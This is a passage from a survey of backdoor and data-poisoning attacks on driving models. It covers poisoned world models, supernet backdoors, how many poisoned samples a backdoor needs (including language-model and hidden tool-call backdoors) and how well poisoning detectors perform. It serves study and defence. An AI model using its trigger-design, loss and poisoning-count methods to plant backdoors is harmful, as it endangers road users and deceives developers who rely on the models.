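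The backdoored encoder helped more when there was little poisoned data. With 0.1% of the PASCAL VOC data poisoned, the dual-source attack succeeded 74.8% of the time, slightly more often than the naive attack did with 0.5% poisoned. An attacker who can supply a backdoored encoder may therefore need fewer poisoned images.

But the published results do not include a backdoored encoder fine-tuned on clean data, the case that matters most for a developer that controls its own dataset. They show that an encoder can strengthen another attack, but not that it can plant a working backdoor in a detector on its own.

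Wang and colleagues also removed the units that were least active on clean images, which should remove a backdoor that depends on specialised units. This weakened both attacks but also made the detectors worse at their ordinary task. They say the attacks themselves reduced accuracy by less than 1% in most cases. But Mask R-CNN's score on clean images fell from 58.7 without an attack to about 54 with either attack, a drop that a developer would probably notice.

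### A world model that erases a cyclist

A video world model predicts the next few frames from the last few, and some driving systems plan from its internal representation of that future. *BadDreamer* (Shuai, Xie and Zeng, 2026) attacked one such system, an open-source pair of networks. VaViM, the world model, predicts the next four frames from the last four, and VaVAM uses VaViM's representation to choose the car's path.

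The researchers started from the published VaViM weights, which they treated as clean, and fine-tuned them on nuScenes clips. In the poisoned clips, they added a delivery rider in yellow, coming towards the car, to the first four frames and left the next four as recorded. Because the rider is missing from the later frames, the model learns that this rider disappears. No one has to falsify a label, because the recorded frames serve as the correct answer.

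Shuai and colleagues then froze the world model and trained VaVAM on clean driving paths. The table gives results for test clips in which the rider or a different object appears in all of the first four frames.

| Fine-tuning data | Object in the test clip | Missing from the predicted frames | Unsafe path | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Yellow rider | 18.8% | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| 2.5% poisoned | Yellow rider | 86.2% | 83.8% | 70.0% |
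| 5% poisoned | Yellow rider | 92.5% | 90.3% | 86.2% |
| 5% poisoned | Rider in blue | 34.2% | 29.7% | 24.6% |
| 5% poisoned | Yellow bicycle | 39.9% | 36.8% | 31.4% |

Compared with the unpoisoned system in the first row, the attack raised the combined failure rate by about 74 percentage points at the higher poisoning rate. When some test clips showed the rider in only part of the first four frames, the combined rate was 64.8%.

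As Shuai and colleagues say, the backdoor responds mainly to the intended rider, but the last two rows show that it also affects other road users. A rider in blue triggered the combined failure in about a quarter of cases, and a yellow bicycle in nearly a third. The researchers do not report how an unpoisoned model handles those two objects, so part of each figure may be ordinary error. If most of these failures come from the poisoning, a developer could discover the fault by testing with ordinary cyclists, without knowing the trigger.

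Standard measures would not have exposed the poisoning, because the poisoned models scored slightly better than the clean one on both the realism of their predicted frames and the accuracy of the planned path in ordinary scenes. Inspecting the clips would work better, since a rider who is close to the car in one frame and gone in the next is easy to recognise as an edit.

The number of test cases is unclear. The appendix lists 28 validation windows for the 5% attack and 14 for the 2.5% attack, but 28 windows tested once each could not produce a rate of 92.5%. The researchers edited the rider into recorded footage and judged only the predicted path. No car or simulator followed that path, so the experiment did not measure collisions.

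*BadDreamer* shows that a planner trained on clean data can inherit a fault from a frozen world model. The world model was poisoned in its last round of training, so the paper does not test whether the fault would survive further training of that model. A supplier could carry out the poisoned round and publish the resulting model. If a developer then froze the weights and trained a planner on clean data, the planner could inherit the fault.

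### A backdoor in one subnetwork

A supernet is a neural network that contains a very large number of smaller subnetworks sharing one set of weights. Software can switch between them while the system runs, so a car might use a large, slow subnetwork when driving cautiously in a storm and a small, fast one in sunshine. Training a supernet can take more than a thousand GPU hours, which gives organisations a reason to share trained ones.

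Oygenblik, Vemulapalli and colleagues (2025), in *VillainNet*, planted a backdoor that works in one chosen subnetwork of a supernet and stays dormant in most others. When they instead used ordinary poisoning, training a supernet on traffic-sign images with a black square added to 10% of them, the backdoor spread to virtually every subnetwork. Training only the target subnetwork on the poisoned images still affected many others, because they share its weights.

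Their method therefore changes the training loss. For the target subnetwork s and another subnetwork s′ chosen at random, it minimises

$$\delta(s, s')\, L\big(F_{s'}(x_p),\, z\big) + p\, L\big(F_s(x_p),\, z_{\text{attack}}\big)$$

where x_p is a marked image, z its true class and z_attack the class the attacker wants. The second term trains the target to give the false answer, and the first trains other subnetworks to give the true one. The distance δ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much two subnetworks differ, for example in the amount of computation they need. Distant subnetworks thus face the strongest pressure to ignore the trigger, while close relatives of the target can share some of the backdoor. The constant p balances the two terms.

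In a January 2026 press release, *Researchers Warn AI ‘Blind Spot’ Could Allow Attackers to Hijack Self-Driving Vehicles*, Georgia Tech claims a 99% success rate and writes that the attack gives hackers control of the vehicle. In the paper, Oygenblik and colleagues tested only image classifiers, using CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs, with a coloured square as the trigger. On the traffic signs, success ranged from 75.0% to 99.6%, depending on the target subnetwork and the design of the supernet. The experiments included no car, weather or steering. A misread sign could cause a dangerous mistake, but it would not let anyone drive the car remotely.

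The attacker must also control the training process and know how the car's software selects subnetworks. The university's claim that the attack could affect any autonomous vehicle that runs on AI is too broad, because a car without a supernet has no subnetworks to target.

The backdoor sometimes also affected subnetworks other than its target. In one CIFAR-10 test, the largest subnetwork gave the attacker's answer for 72.3% of marked images, although the target was a smaller one. To measure how hard the backdoor is to find, the researchers sampled 1,000 subnetworks from each of 12 poisoned supernets and found between 4 and 67 per supernet with an unusually high attack success rate. A defender who tests subnetworks at random would therefore need about 15 to 250 tries on average to find one, depending on the version of the attack. The mean across the versions is 66 tries, which is the source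 of the university's statement that detection takes 66 times more computing power.

That estimate may be too low for a defender who does not know the trigger, because the researchers identified the affected subnetworks using marked images. In the hardest version, none of the 1,000 sampled subnetworks gave the attacker's answer more than 11.1% of the time. A method that has to guess the trigger could easily miss such a weak effect.

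A carmaker, however, could test every subnetwork it plans to use instead of searching at random. A supernet can contain up to 10¹⁹ subnetworks, but a car might use only a few, and the backdoor does harm only if it targets one of those. The carmaker could also fine-tune the supernet on its own data before release, but the published success rates were measured without this step.

### Who depends on other people's weights

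Research systems often start from published weights. Shuai and colleagues did so with VaViM, and Parsons and Li fine-tuned a published LiDAR detector in *Mirage*. There is less evidence that commercial developers do the same. Shuai and colleagues write that developers often adapt driving world models from open-source versions, but they name no company that does. Waymo's simulator builds on Genie 3, but that model comes from Google, which has the same parent company as Waymo, so this is not an example of using weights from an outside source.

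Smaller developers have the strongest reason to use public weights because training is expensive. A company with a large fleet can more easily afford to train from scratch, or to retrain a downloaded network so thoroughly that little of the original remains. But it might still use a public model for less visible work, such as labelling or selecting clips, and a backdoored labelling model could cause the harm described earlier.

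An attacker who publishes a backdoored model avoids several obstacles to poisoning data. The attacker needs no access to the developer's footage, does not depend on capture rules and adds no false labels that a reviewer might notice. The trigger only has to appear in front of the finished car. Controlling the original training also lets the attacker use methods that poisoned data alone cannot reproduce, such as the special loss in *VillainNet*. One popular model can carry the same backdoor to many developers.

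However, the attacker depends on a developer to choose the backdoored model over its competitors, keep the affected layers and change them little enough for the backdoor to survive. An annotator who tampers with a batch of labels at least knows which company will receive it. An outsider who uploads a model may never learn whether a carmaker used it, although a supplier under contract would know.

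The two channels also differ in how a developer can recover. Cleaning the dataset and retraining does not help if each new version starts from the same backdoored weights. The developer can recover by retraining from a trusted backbone, unless an automatic labeller built on the old one has already added errors to the dataset.

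## How many poisoned frames a backdoor needs

An attacker who cannot supply a model's weights has to get enough poisoned examples into its training data. Researchers usually report the amount as a poisoning rate, but an attacker staging scenes on a road and a developer deciding how many files to inspect both need the poison count k. The count is the rate multiplied by N, the size of the training set. It is easy to calculate for a small public dataset, but it is much harder to tell what the result means for a carmaker with millions of clips.

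### Rates and counts in driving studies

Two studies from 2025 used some of the higher poisoning rates in driving research. Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, poisoned 10% of the training images for four lane detectors. They calculated where on the road a change would most affect a detector's output, and used an image generator to add mud or a small traffic cone there. They also changed the labels to remove the lanes, shift them 60 pixels sideways or rotate them by 9 degrees.

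With mud as the trigger, average success ranged from 81% to 95% on TuSimple, depending on the detector, and from 67% to 76% on CULane, another public lane dataset. CULane has about 24 times as many training images, so the same poisoning rate meant roughly 8,800 poisoned images instead of 360. Despite the larger count, the attack succeeded less often on CULane. Liao and colleagues attribute this to its crowded city streets, since TuSimple shows mostly highways. When they photographed real cones on closed roads, the attack succeeded in 57 of 100 images.

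In *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025) attacked offline reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from a fixed set of recorded drives with a reward for each action. Their trigger was a manoeuvre by two other cars, such as overtaking the self-driving car at the same time. They changed the recorded actions and rewards so that the model would respond by suddenly turning left or braking.

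When 10% of the data was poisoned to make the simulated car turn left in response to a trigger, the car failed to finish its drive in 56% to 100% of tests with the trigger. A clean model tested without the trigger failed in 0% to 23%. Poisoning 20% to 40% of the data made the attack more effective but also worsened ordinary driving.

The 10% figure understates how much data this attacker supplies. Chen and colleagues added an equal number of decoys, in which other cars performed a similar manoeuvre and the self-driving car responded correctly. The decoys reduced failures caused by similar but harmless manoeuvres from at least 78% of tests to at most 13%.

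The table compares these results with those of earlier studies. "Full" means that the poisoned data were present throughout training on the driving task.

| Study | Task and data | Poisoning rate | Poison count | Training | Result with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Lanes, TuSimple | 0.6–2.8% of images | 20–100 | Full | Average error of 16–25° |
| Liao and colleagues | Lanes, TuSimple | 10% of images | About 360 | Full | 81–95% success |
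| Liao and colleagues | Lanes, CULane | 10% of images | About 8,800 | Full | 67–76% success |
| Zhang, Zhu and colleagues | Vehicles, KITTI LiDAR | 2–14% of frames | 64–446 | Full | Over half to 92% of vehicles missed |
| Parsons and Li | Pedestrians and cyclists, KITTI LiDAR | 0.5% of frames | 16 | Fine-tuning | 73% classified as cars |
| Patel and colleagues | Traffic lights, simulator | 8% of lights | 3 lights, or about 3,000 images | Fine-tuning | Accuracy of 77% instead of 98% |
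| Messaoud and colleagues | Vehicle paths, nuScenes | 5% of examples | About 1,600 | Full | Average error of 6.7 metres instead of 3.5 |
| Shuai and colleagues | Video prediction, nuScenes | 2.5–5% of clips | Rate only | Fine-tuning | 70–86% combined failure |
| Chen and colleagues | Complete driving task, simulator | 10% of recorded drives | Rate only | Full | 56–100% of drives failed |

(The 3,000 images assume that each traffic light appears equally often.)

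These amounts were enough, but smaller ones might have worked too, since even the smallest amounts that Han and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues tested were effective. The lowest count in the table, 16, is the least certain because Parsons and Li did not test their trigger on an unpoisoned model.

The percentages also have different denominators. Zhang and colleagues put the trigger on two-thirds of the vehicles in each poisoned frame, so poisoning 14% of frames puts the trigger on only about 9% of all vehicles, if the poisoned frames contain a typical number of vehicles.

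### Frames and scenes

Even a rate measured in frames can describe very different attacks. nuScenes has 28,130 labelled training frames, so a rate of 0.5% is about 141 frames. Each scene lasts 20 seconds and has two labelled frames per second, or 40 in all, so four scenes could contain all the poisoned frames. An attacker might then need a marked object in view for only about 70 seconds of recording. The same 141 frames could also be spread over 141 scenes, a fifth of those in the training set.

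| Dataset | Training frames | 0.5% of frames | Fewest scenes needed | Most scenes affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, as Parsons and Li used it | 3,260 | 16 | Not grouped by scene | Not grouped by scene |
| nuScenes | 28,130 | 141 | 4 | 141 of 700 |
| Waymo Open | About 158,000 | 790 | 4 | 790 of 798 |
| BDD100K | 70,000 | 350 | 350 | 350 of 70,000 |

The BDD100K row uses the dataset's main set of labelled images, which has one image per video. Poisoning 0.5% of those images therefore requires 350 videos. In Waymo Open, the same share of frames could come from four drives or from nearly all of them.

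Forty frames from one scene probably teach a model less than 40 frames from different places. *Towards Class-Oriented Poisoning Attacks Against Neural Networks* (2020) tested exact copies in an attack that causes general errors and uses no trigger. One poisoned image produced a test error of 54.8%, but 500 copies of it produced 41.1%. Consecutive frames are not exact copies, because the trigger changes in size and angle as the car approaches, so 40 of them are presumably worth somewhere between one and 40 separate examples to an attacker. The success of the more varied selections in the *TransCAB* experiments also suggests that variety helps.

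Concentrating the poison in a few scenes makes it harder to find. If a developer checks every frame of seven random nuScenes scenes, the chance of including at least one poisoned scene is about 4% when four scenes are poisoned and about 79% when the poison is spread over 141.

### Does more clean data dilute the poison?

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, as many researchers have assumed. If so, a larger training set would need more poison. They trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and gave larger models proportionally more text. To make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, they added documents that each contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random word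 fragments.

One hundred poisoned documents did not work, but 250 worked at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text and 0.0035% of the smallest model's. Each setting used three training runs with different random seeds.

Larger models can learn from fewer examples, which might have hidden a dilution effect. Souly and colleagues therefore trained the two smaller models on half and twice the usual amount of text, and got the same result. They also fine-tuned an existing model with 8 billion parameters, varying the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The number of poisoned examples still largely determined whether the backdoor formed.

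Some arithmetic suggests why. Suppose each training step uses B examples, so a full pass through the data takes N/B steps. A step contains Bk/N poisoned examples on average, and the total in one pass is

$$\frac{N}{B} \times \frac{Bk}{N} = k$$

If a developer trains for a fixed number of full passes through the dataset, adding clean data doesn't change how many times the model trains on poisoned examples. They become rarer in each step, but there are more steps. New examples that don't contain the trigger don't contradict the backdoor either. If the developer instead fixes the number of steps at S, the model trains on poisoned examples about SBk/N times, where B is the batch size, k is the number of poisoned examples and N is the size of the dataset. Doubling the dataset with clean data halves that number, so a carmaker with a fixed computing budget could dilute the poison somewhat.

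This calculation leaves out forgetting. In another test, Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text after a backdoor had formed, and the backdoor's success rate slowly fell. How quickly it fell depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the earlier training.

The number 250 does not carry over to other tasks. *SilentCall* (2026) fine-tuned a language model with 4 billion parameters to make hidden calls to software tools. In 161 runs, no backdoor reached 90% success with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those 750 were 49% of the data. Backdoors became common from about 1,000. The number of poisoned examples again predicted success better than their share of the data did, although the amount of clean data varied only fourfold.

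### Evidence from images

Most image experiments cannot show whether a backdoor's success depends on the number of poisoned images or on the poisoning rate, because they vary the rate within one dataset and so change both together. In *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023), for example, poisoning 1% of 40,000 small photographs gave a 68% success rate, and poisoning 10% gave 97%. *CIS-BA* (2025) used a person holding an umbrella overhead as the trigger for an object detector, and success levelled off above a poisoning rate of 0.9%.

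Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, came closer to a direct test. They trained models on 3 million pairs from the web to match images with captions. Adding a small patch to 300 images (0.01%) and giving them captions for the attacker's chosen class produced a backdoor that worked about 50% of the time. The success rate stayed almost constant when they trained on smaller datasets, and larger models were easier to backdoor.

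Carlini and Terzis's targeted poisoning results give less support to the idea that a constant number of poisoned images is enough regardless of dataset size. Three poisoned images among 3 million changed the classification of one chosen picture 40% of the time. In a different collection of 15 million images, poisoning at the same rate (15 images) succeeded only 20% of the time. They read this as showing that the larger collection was not much harder to poison. The result resembles the one for CULane, where a larger and more varied dataset resisted more poison. The content of the data seems to matter as well as its size.

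*Universal Backdoor Attacks* (2023) kept the number of poisoned images at 12,000 while enlarging the dataset from 2,000 classes to 6,000. The success rate of its main attack fell from 99.7% to 47.3%, and a simpler attack fell from almost 100% to almost zero. But these attacks aim to make the model output any class the attacker chooses, so 12,000 images provide six per class in the smallest dataset and two in the largest. The drop could come from having fewer poisoned images per class rather than more clean data.

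There is also a theoretical case for a constant rate. The *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) considers the best possible defence. If the most efficient learner needs n clean examples to classify a particular input correctly, the conjecture is that any defence can tolerate at most about

$$k_{\max} \propto \frac{N}{n}$$

poisoned examples. This limit rises in proportion to the dataset. With n = 1,000, a set of one million examples could tolerate something like 1,000 poisoned ones, and a set of ten million could tolerate 10,000. The conjecture also implies that inputs that are hard to learn are easier to attack.

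The conjecture is consistent with the language-model results because it concerns the limit of what an ideal defence could achieve, while Souly and colleagues measured ordinary training with no defence. Together they suggest that a larger dataset might help a developer resist poisoning, but only if the developer uses a method that exploits the extra data.

No published driving experiment appears to have kept the number of poisoned samples fixed while enlarging the dataset. A simple test would be to train on a tenth, a third and all of the scenes in nuScenes or Waymo Open, with the same poisoned clips each time.

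### Two estimates for a production dataset

Without such a test, the two assumptions give very different answers for a carmaker. A training set of one million ten-second clips, the size Tesla reported in 2021, would contain 20 million labelled frames, assuming two per second. The table scales up three results from driving research to that size.

| Original experiment | Frames needed if the count is constant | Frames needed if the rate is constant | Ratio |
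|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues, 20 of 3,626 | 20 | About 110,000 | 5,500 |
| Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 64 of 3,187 | 64 | About 400,000 | 6,300 |
| Liao and colleagues, 8,800 of 88,000 | 8,800 | 2 million | 230 |

The ratio is the production dataset's size divided by the experiment's, so it measures how far each result has to be extrapolated, not how strong each attack is.

In the first row, the poisoned frames would fit in a single clip if a backdoor needs a constant count, but would fill about 5,500 clips if it needs a constant rate. A few people staging scenes could hardly get thousands of clips past a carmaker's capture rules. An annotation vendor that labels 1% of the clips would handle 10,000 and could reach the higher number by falsifying more than half of them, but even a light check would reveal that much tampering. A backdoored automatic labeller could reach it most easily,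 provided the trigger appeared in enough footage.

The lower estimate is probably too low. Twenty frames from one clip would be nearly identical, and a production dataset covers far more kinds of road than TuSimple. The higher estimate assumes that an attack must poison a constant fraction of the dataset, which the language-model experiments and part of the image evidence contradict. A cautious developer should plan for a count much closer to the lower estimate, in the tens to thousands of frames, because assuming a constant fraction could lead it to dismiss an attack that works.

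The estimates are also closer together when a developer fine-tunes on a small dataset. If engineers fine-tune only on 10,000 clips of one rare situation, a poisoning rate of 0.55% is about 1,100 frames, or 55 clips.

### What raises or lowers the number

*Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (2025) trained models to copy recorded driving actions and poisoned 5% of the frames labelled "gas". A red square trigger was about as effective at 5 by 5 pixels as at larger sizes. A patch of random noise had a weaker and less consistent effect. A trigger's clarity therefore seems to matter more than its size, although a real object covers fewer pixels as it gets farther away. The triggers in the lane study covered 900 pixels, about 0.1% of the image.

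Complicated triggers need more poisoned data. In the reinforcement-learning study, a trigger in which two cars overtook together worked in every test on the hardest roads, while one in which one car braked as the other overtook worked in 56%. At a fixed poisoning rate, the attack's success rate also fell as Chen and colleagues added more cars to the trigger.

**Labels and the choice of examples.** Clean-label poisoning usually needs more examples than dirty-label poisoning. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Wicked Oddities*, reduced that number by choosing unusual images. Their attacker supplies images for only one class and knows nothing about the other classes or the developer's model. The attacker runs each image through a public pretrained network to get a list of features z, then calculates its average distance from its 50 nearest neighbours in the class:

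$$s(x) = \frac{1}{50} \sum_{i=1}^{50} \left( 1 - \frac{z \cdot z_i}{\lVert z \rVert\, \lVert z_i \rVert} \right)$$

The images with the highest scores look least like the rest of their class. The model has trouble recognising them, so it relies more on the trigger, as it does when the labels are wrong.

On CIFAR-10, adding a simple patch to 250 random images of the target class (0.5% of the dataset) gave a success rate of 31%. Choosing the 250 images by score raised it to 90%, a higher rate than 1,000 random images gave. Choosing by score helped much less on the German traffic sign dataset GTSRB, where applying it to 5% of one class raised the patch's success rate only from 6% to 10%. With a wave pattern across the whole image as the trigger, the rate rose from 48% to 55%. A method that cuts the number of poisoned images needed by three-quarters on everyday photographs may therefore help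 little on road signs.

**Class balance.** In those experiments, 5% of the target class was 0.5% of CIFAR-10 but 0.19% of GTSRB, which has more classes, and they vary in size. A small share of the whole dataset can be a large share of a rare class, as with Dahme's relabelled truck recordings. An attacker who wants a car to misread ambulances may need to poison far fewer frames than one who targets ordinary cars, but there are also fewer ambulance frames to tamper with.

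Developers can compensate for rare classes by showing some frames more often than others during training. If they show every frame with an ambulance ten times, they also repeat the poisoned ones, so 20 poisoned frames get as many exposures as 200 shown once. Extra passes through the whole dataset repeat every example. Parsons and Li fine-tuned their detector for about 40 passes, which makes roughly 640 exposures to the 16 poisoned frames. Carlini and Terzis trained for 30 passes, which makes about 9,000 exposures to 300 poisoned images. Language models are typically trained on most of their text about once, so 250 poisoned documents may have meant only about 250 exposures.

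The experiment with copied images suggests that repetition does not fully replace variety. Souly and colleagues found that a backdoor needed more poisoned examples when many were packed into the same training steps. They suspect that a model has to take a certain number of separate steps on poisoned data to learn the backdoor. If that also holds for driving models, shuffling a dataset would help an attacker whose frames all come from one scene, because it would spread them over many steps.

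## Tests of methods that detect poisoned data

The amount of poisoned data a backdoor needs also depends on training settings such as the learning rate, and developers can measure it for their own setup. *Mithridates* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2023) describes a test that uses a poisoned copy of the training data. Developers cover 5% of each chosen image with an artificial pattern, change the image's label to that of a common class, train a model, and measure how often the pattern produces that label. They repeat the test with different amounts of poisoned data. The "resistance point" is roughly the poisoning rate at which the attack success rate is halfway between its lowest and highest values.

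Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov argue that this pattern is easier to learn than any realistic trigger, so real attacks should need more poisoned data. An attacker has no reason to plant a trigger that large, because a patch of that size can fool an unpoisoned model. For one model trained on CIFAR-10, the resistance point was 0.006% of the training data, or three images.

Engineers can then search for training settings that maximise

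$$\alpha A_{\text{clean}} - (1-\alpha) A_{\text{backdoor}}$$

where A_clean is accuracy on ordinary images and A_backdoor is the success rate of the test pattern. An engineer who would give up 3 points of accuracy to cut the backdoor's success from 100% to zero would set α to 100/103, or about 0.97. On image and text tasks, the search raised resistance three- to fivefold with a slight loss of accuracy. A fivefold gain on three images is still only 15 images. Settings that keep a model from learning small groups of odd examples can also make it worse at rare classes, which for a driving model might include ambulances.

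*Mithridates* covers classification, so a carmaker would have to design an equally easy test backdoor for bounding boxes. Testing on a small sample would save computing time, but if a backdoor needs about the same number of poisoned examples regardless of dataset size, the tolerable percentage of poisoned data measured on the sample would be too high for the full dataset.

### Outliers among learned features

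*Mithridates* measures vulnerability but does not find poisoned examples. Many methods that do look for them train a model on the suspect data and examine the features it computes for each example. They assume that poisoned examples look different from the rest of their class in those features. One method, spectral signatures, finds the direction v along which a class varies most and gives each example the score

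$$s_i = \big((f_i - \mu_c) \cdot v\big)^2$$

where f_i is the example's list of features and μ_c is the class average. It removes the examples with the highest scores. Activation clustering divides each class into two groups and flags the smaller one. SPECTRE estimates the average and spread of each class in a way that outliers barely affect, then rescales the features so that poisoned examples stand out more.

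*Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) tested all three against FLIP, the label-only attack described earlier. The attack falsified 1,500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training labels. One backdoor made the model classify trucks as deer, and another made it classify dogs as cats. The table shows how many correctly labelled images each method deleted to catch 90% of the false labels.

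| Method | Trucks as deer | Dogs as cats |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 11,145 | Caught only 76% after deleting half of every class |
| Activation clustering | 8,630 | 23,617 |
| SPECTRE | 8,555 | Caught only 85% after deleting half of every class |

The researchers needed the true list of false labels to find these cut-offs, and a developer would not have that list.

These methods do badly here because the model has already learned from the false labels. As it learns to call certain trucks "deer", its features for those trucks move closer to its features for real deer, which shrinks the mismatch that would have revealed the false labels.

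### Examples that a model learns too quickly

Anti-backdoor learning assumes that a model learns a trigger faster than it learns the real task, so the loss on poisoned examples should fall early. The software isolates the examples with the lowest loss after a short period of training and later trains the model to unlearn them. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov credit the method with resisting poisoning of up to half the dataset, but list it among defences that require substantial changes to the training process. Engineers have to choose the loss threshold, the share of examples to isolate and when to begin unlearning.

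The assumption that a model learns poisoned examples first looks weaker for driving data. A model may learn thousands of nearly identical frames of empty motorway just as quickly as the poisoned ones. If only a few dozen frames in a large dataset are poisoned, the model may also train on them too rarely for their loss to fall first.

Another way to use the loss is to flag the examples that the model still fits poorly after training ends. When Dey and Islam tried this on the FLIP labels, catching 90% of the false labels meant deleting 14,382 clean images in the truck test and 29,393 in the dog test. By the end of training, the model had fitted many of the false labels too.

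### Auditing labels with an independent network

A label audit compares each label with those of similar images. For image i with label z_i, a simple audit finds the k images with the most similar features and calculates the share that have a different label:

$$d_i = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}_k(i)} \mathbf{1}[z_j \neq z_i]$$

Dey and Islam ran this audit on features from different networks and measured its performance with AUROC, the chance that a random poisoned example gets a higher score than a random clean one (0.5 is no better than guessing). On the dog labels, the AUROC was 0.546 with features from the poisoned model and 0.967 with features from DINOv2, a public image network trained without labels. It was 0.995 with features from a copy of the first network trained on correct labels. This last test was only a control, but it shows that the false labels had made the poisoned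 model's features worse.

A second audit compares each image's features with the average features of every class and flags the image if it is closer to a class other than its own. With DINOv2 features, the audit caught 90% of the false labels but also deleted 69 clean images in the truck test and 2,082 in the dog test.

The researchers then retrained the model on the remaining data. After the audit deleted about 6% of the data, the truck backdoor's success rate fell from 99.7% to 0.2%. The dog backdoor's fell from 94.7% to 24.3%, compared with 6.1% for a model trained on correct labels. After SPECTRE deleted 20% of the data, the success rates were 1.0% for the truck backdoor and 51.3% for the dog backdoor.

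The audit works less well when two classes look alike. No truck picture had mostly deer as neighbours, but 265 dog pictures had at least as many cats as other animals around them, so an attacker could relabel those as cats without the new labels standing out. Vans and cars may look similar enough to cause the same problem.

A method can also score higher on detection but leave a stronger backdoor. On the dog labels, Confident Learning, a published method for finding label errors, had a slightly higher AUROC than the class-average audit (0.959 compared with 0.951). When both deleted the same number of images, the backdoor's success rate was 67.3% after Confident Learning and 25.7% after the audit. AUROC measures the ranking of all 50,000 images, but a developer deletes only the few thousand ranked most suspicious.

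Running DINOv2 over the dataset for the audit took about 8% as long as training the model once. But all of these tests used CIFAR-10, and DINOv2 recognises that kind of picture well. Dey and Islam did not test DINOv2 on images unlike its training images, and LiDAR sweeps would need a different network.

### A few verified examples

Label audits have less evidence of poisoning when the poisoned images are correctly labelled. In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026; not the lane-detection group) tested clean-label attacks that hid 500 poisoned images among the 50,000 in CIFAR-10. A neighbour-based label audit found between 19 and 219 of them, depending on the attack.

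Their own method starts with 22 images that an expert has already checked: two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two confirmed poisoned ones. A network trained on a separate collection, CIFAR-100, turns each image into features. SAGE then estimates the probability that image i is poisoned as a weighted average over the verified set G:

$$\hat{g}_i = \frac{\sum_{j \in G} e^{\tau\, \mathrm{sim}(i,j)}\, g_j}{\sum_{j \in G} e^{\tau\, \mathrm{sim}(i,j)}}$$

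Here g_j is 1 for a poisoned image and 0 for a clean one, sim measures the similarity of two images' features, and τ controls how much more the closest matches count. SAGE deletes an image if the result is at least 0.5.

Against targeted attacks, which have no trigger, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images on average and kept the attack success rate at 5% or less. On Tiny ImageNet, a larger dataset with 200 classes, it found only about half of the poisoned images, but the success rate still fell from 30% to 10%.

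SAGE was less successful against backdoors. The table gives attack success rates on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the images poisoned. Narcissus optimises its trigger without the developer's training data, and Wicked Oddities, described earlier, poisons unusual images.

| Backdoor | No defence | Activation clustering | SPECTRE | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91% | 4% | 12% | 13% |
| Wicked Oddities, small patch | 90% | 89% | 90% | 27% |
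| Wicked Oddities, blended image | 94% | 94% | 56% | 46% |
| Wicked Oddities, wave pattern | 94% | 94% | 76% | 34% |

Activation clustering almost eliminated one backdoor but had no effect on three others, so a developer who tested it on only one backdoor could misjudge it. Another method, FLARE, cut the success rates of all four backdoors to 10% or less but deleted so much data that accuracy fell to between 46% and 55%.

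SAGE is better suited to cleaning up after an attack than to discovering one, because a developer with two confirmed poisoned images already knows about the attack. SAGE deleted about 200 clean images when Han and colleagues took the same number of clean examples from each class, but roughly 1,500 to 2,200 when they picked the examples at random. To get a similar benefit from balanced examples, a driving developer might need verified examples of each kind of road user at night and in rain.

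### When very few frames are poisoned

SAGE's false-alarm rate in the targeted tests was about 0.5% to 1%. Because only 1% of the dataset was poisoned, between a third and a half of the images it deleted were clean. A production dataset could contain far less poison, which would make that share larger at the same false-alarm rate.

Suppose 40 of 100,000 frames are poisoned, and a filter catches 95% of poisoned frames while falsely flagging 1% of clean ones. It flags 38 poisoned frames and about 1,000 clean ones. If π is the poisoning rate, r the share of poison caught and f the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are right is

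$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f} = \frac{38}{1{,}038} \approx 3.7\%$$

Reviewers would open about 27 frames for each poisoned one they found. Reviewing every flagged frame, at two minutes each, would take one person about 35 hours. In a dataset of 20 million frames, the same 1% false-alarm rate would produce 200,000 false alarms, which would take one person more than three working years to review. Even in the smaller dataset, the false-alarm rate would have to fall below 0.04% for most flagged frames to be poisoned.

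Two minutes may also be too short. Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of poisoned images whose labels were correct.

A developer could skip the review and delete everything flagged, which would remove 1% of the data. The filter missed two poisoned frames, fewer than in any of the driving experiments described above, so deletion might well stop the attack. But the filter is likely to flag unusual frames, and the dataset may have few others like them.

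Requiring two different filters to agree could reduce reviewers' work. If the filters' mistakes were unrelated, they would jointly flag about 36 poisoned frames and 10 clean ones. In practice, both filters might flag the same clean frames, such as those showing a snowplough or an overturned lorry. Reviewers can also group the flagged frames by content, since 38 frames with the same object on a car roof are easier to notice together than one at a time.

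### Why object detectors are harder to check

The methods above score whole images that have one label each. A driving frame can contain dozens of objects, so a developer would have to score each object separately. With 20 objects per frame, 100,000 frames contain two million objects, so a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 20,000 false alarms.

A deleted box is even harder to detect, because there is no label to audit. The developer has to search the unlabelled parts of each frame, for example by running an independent detector and listing the objects it finds that have no matching box. Many of these will be unrelated to poisoning, such as distant cars that the labelling instructions said to ignore, reflections in windows or objects that annotators missed by accident.

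If 5% of the pedestrians in a driving dataset are wheelchair users or people carrying large objects, activation clustering could flag them as poisoned because they form a smaller group. Deleting those examples would make the model worse at detecting people who are already under-represented.

### Scanning the finished model

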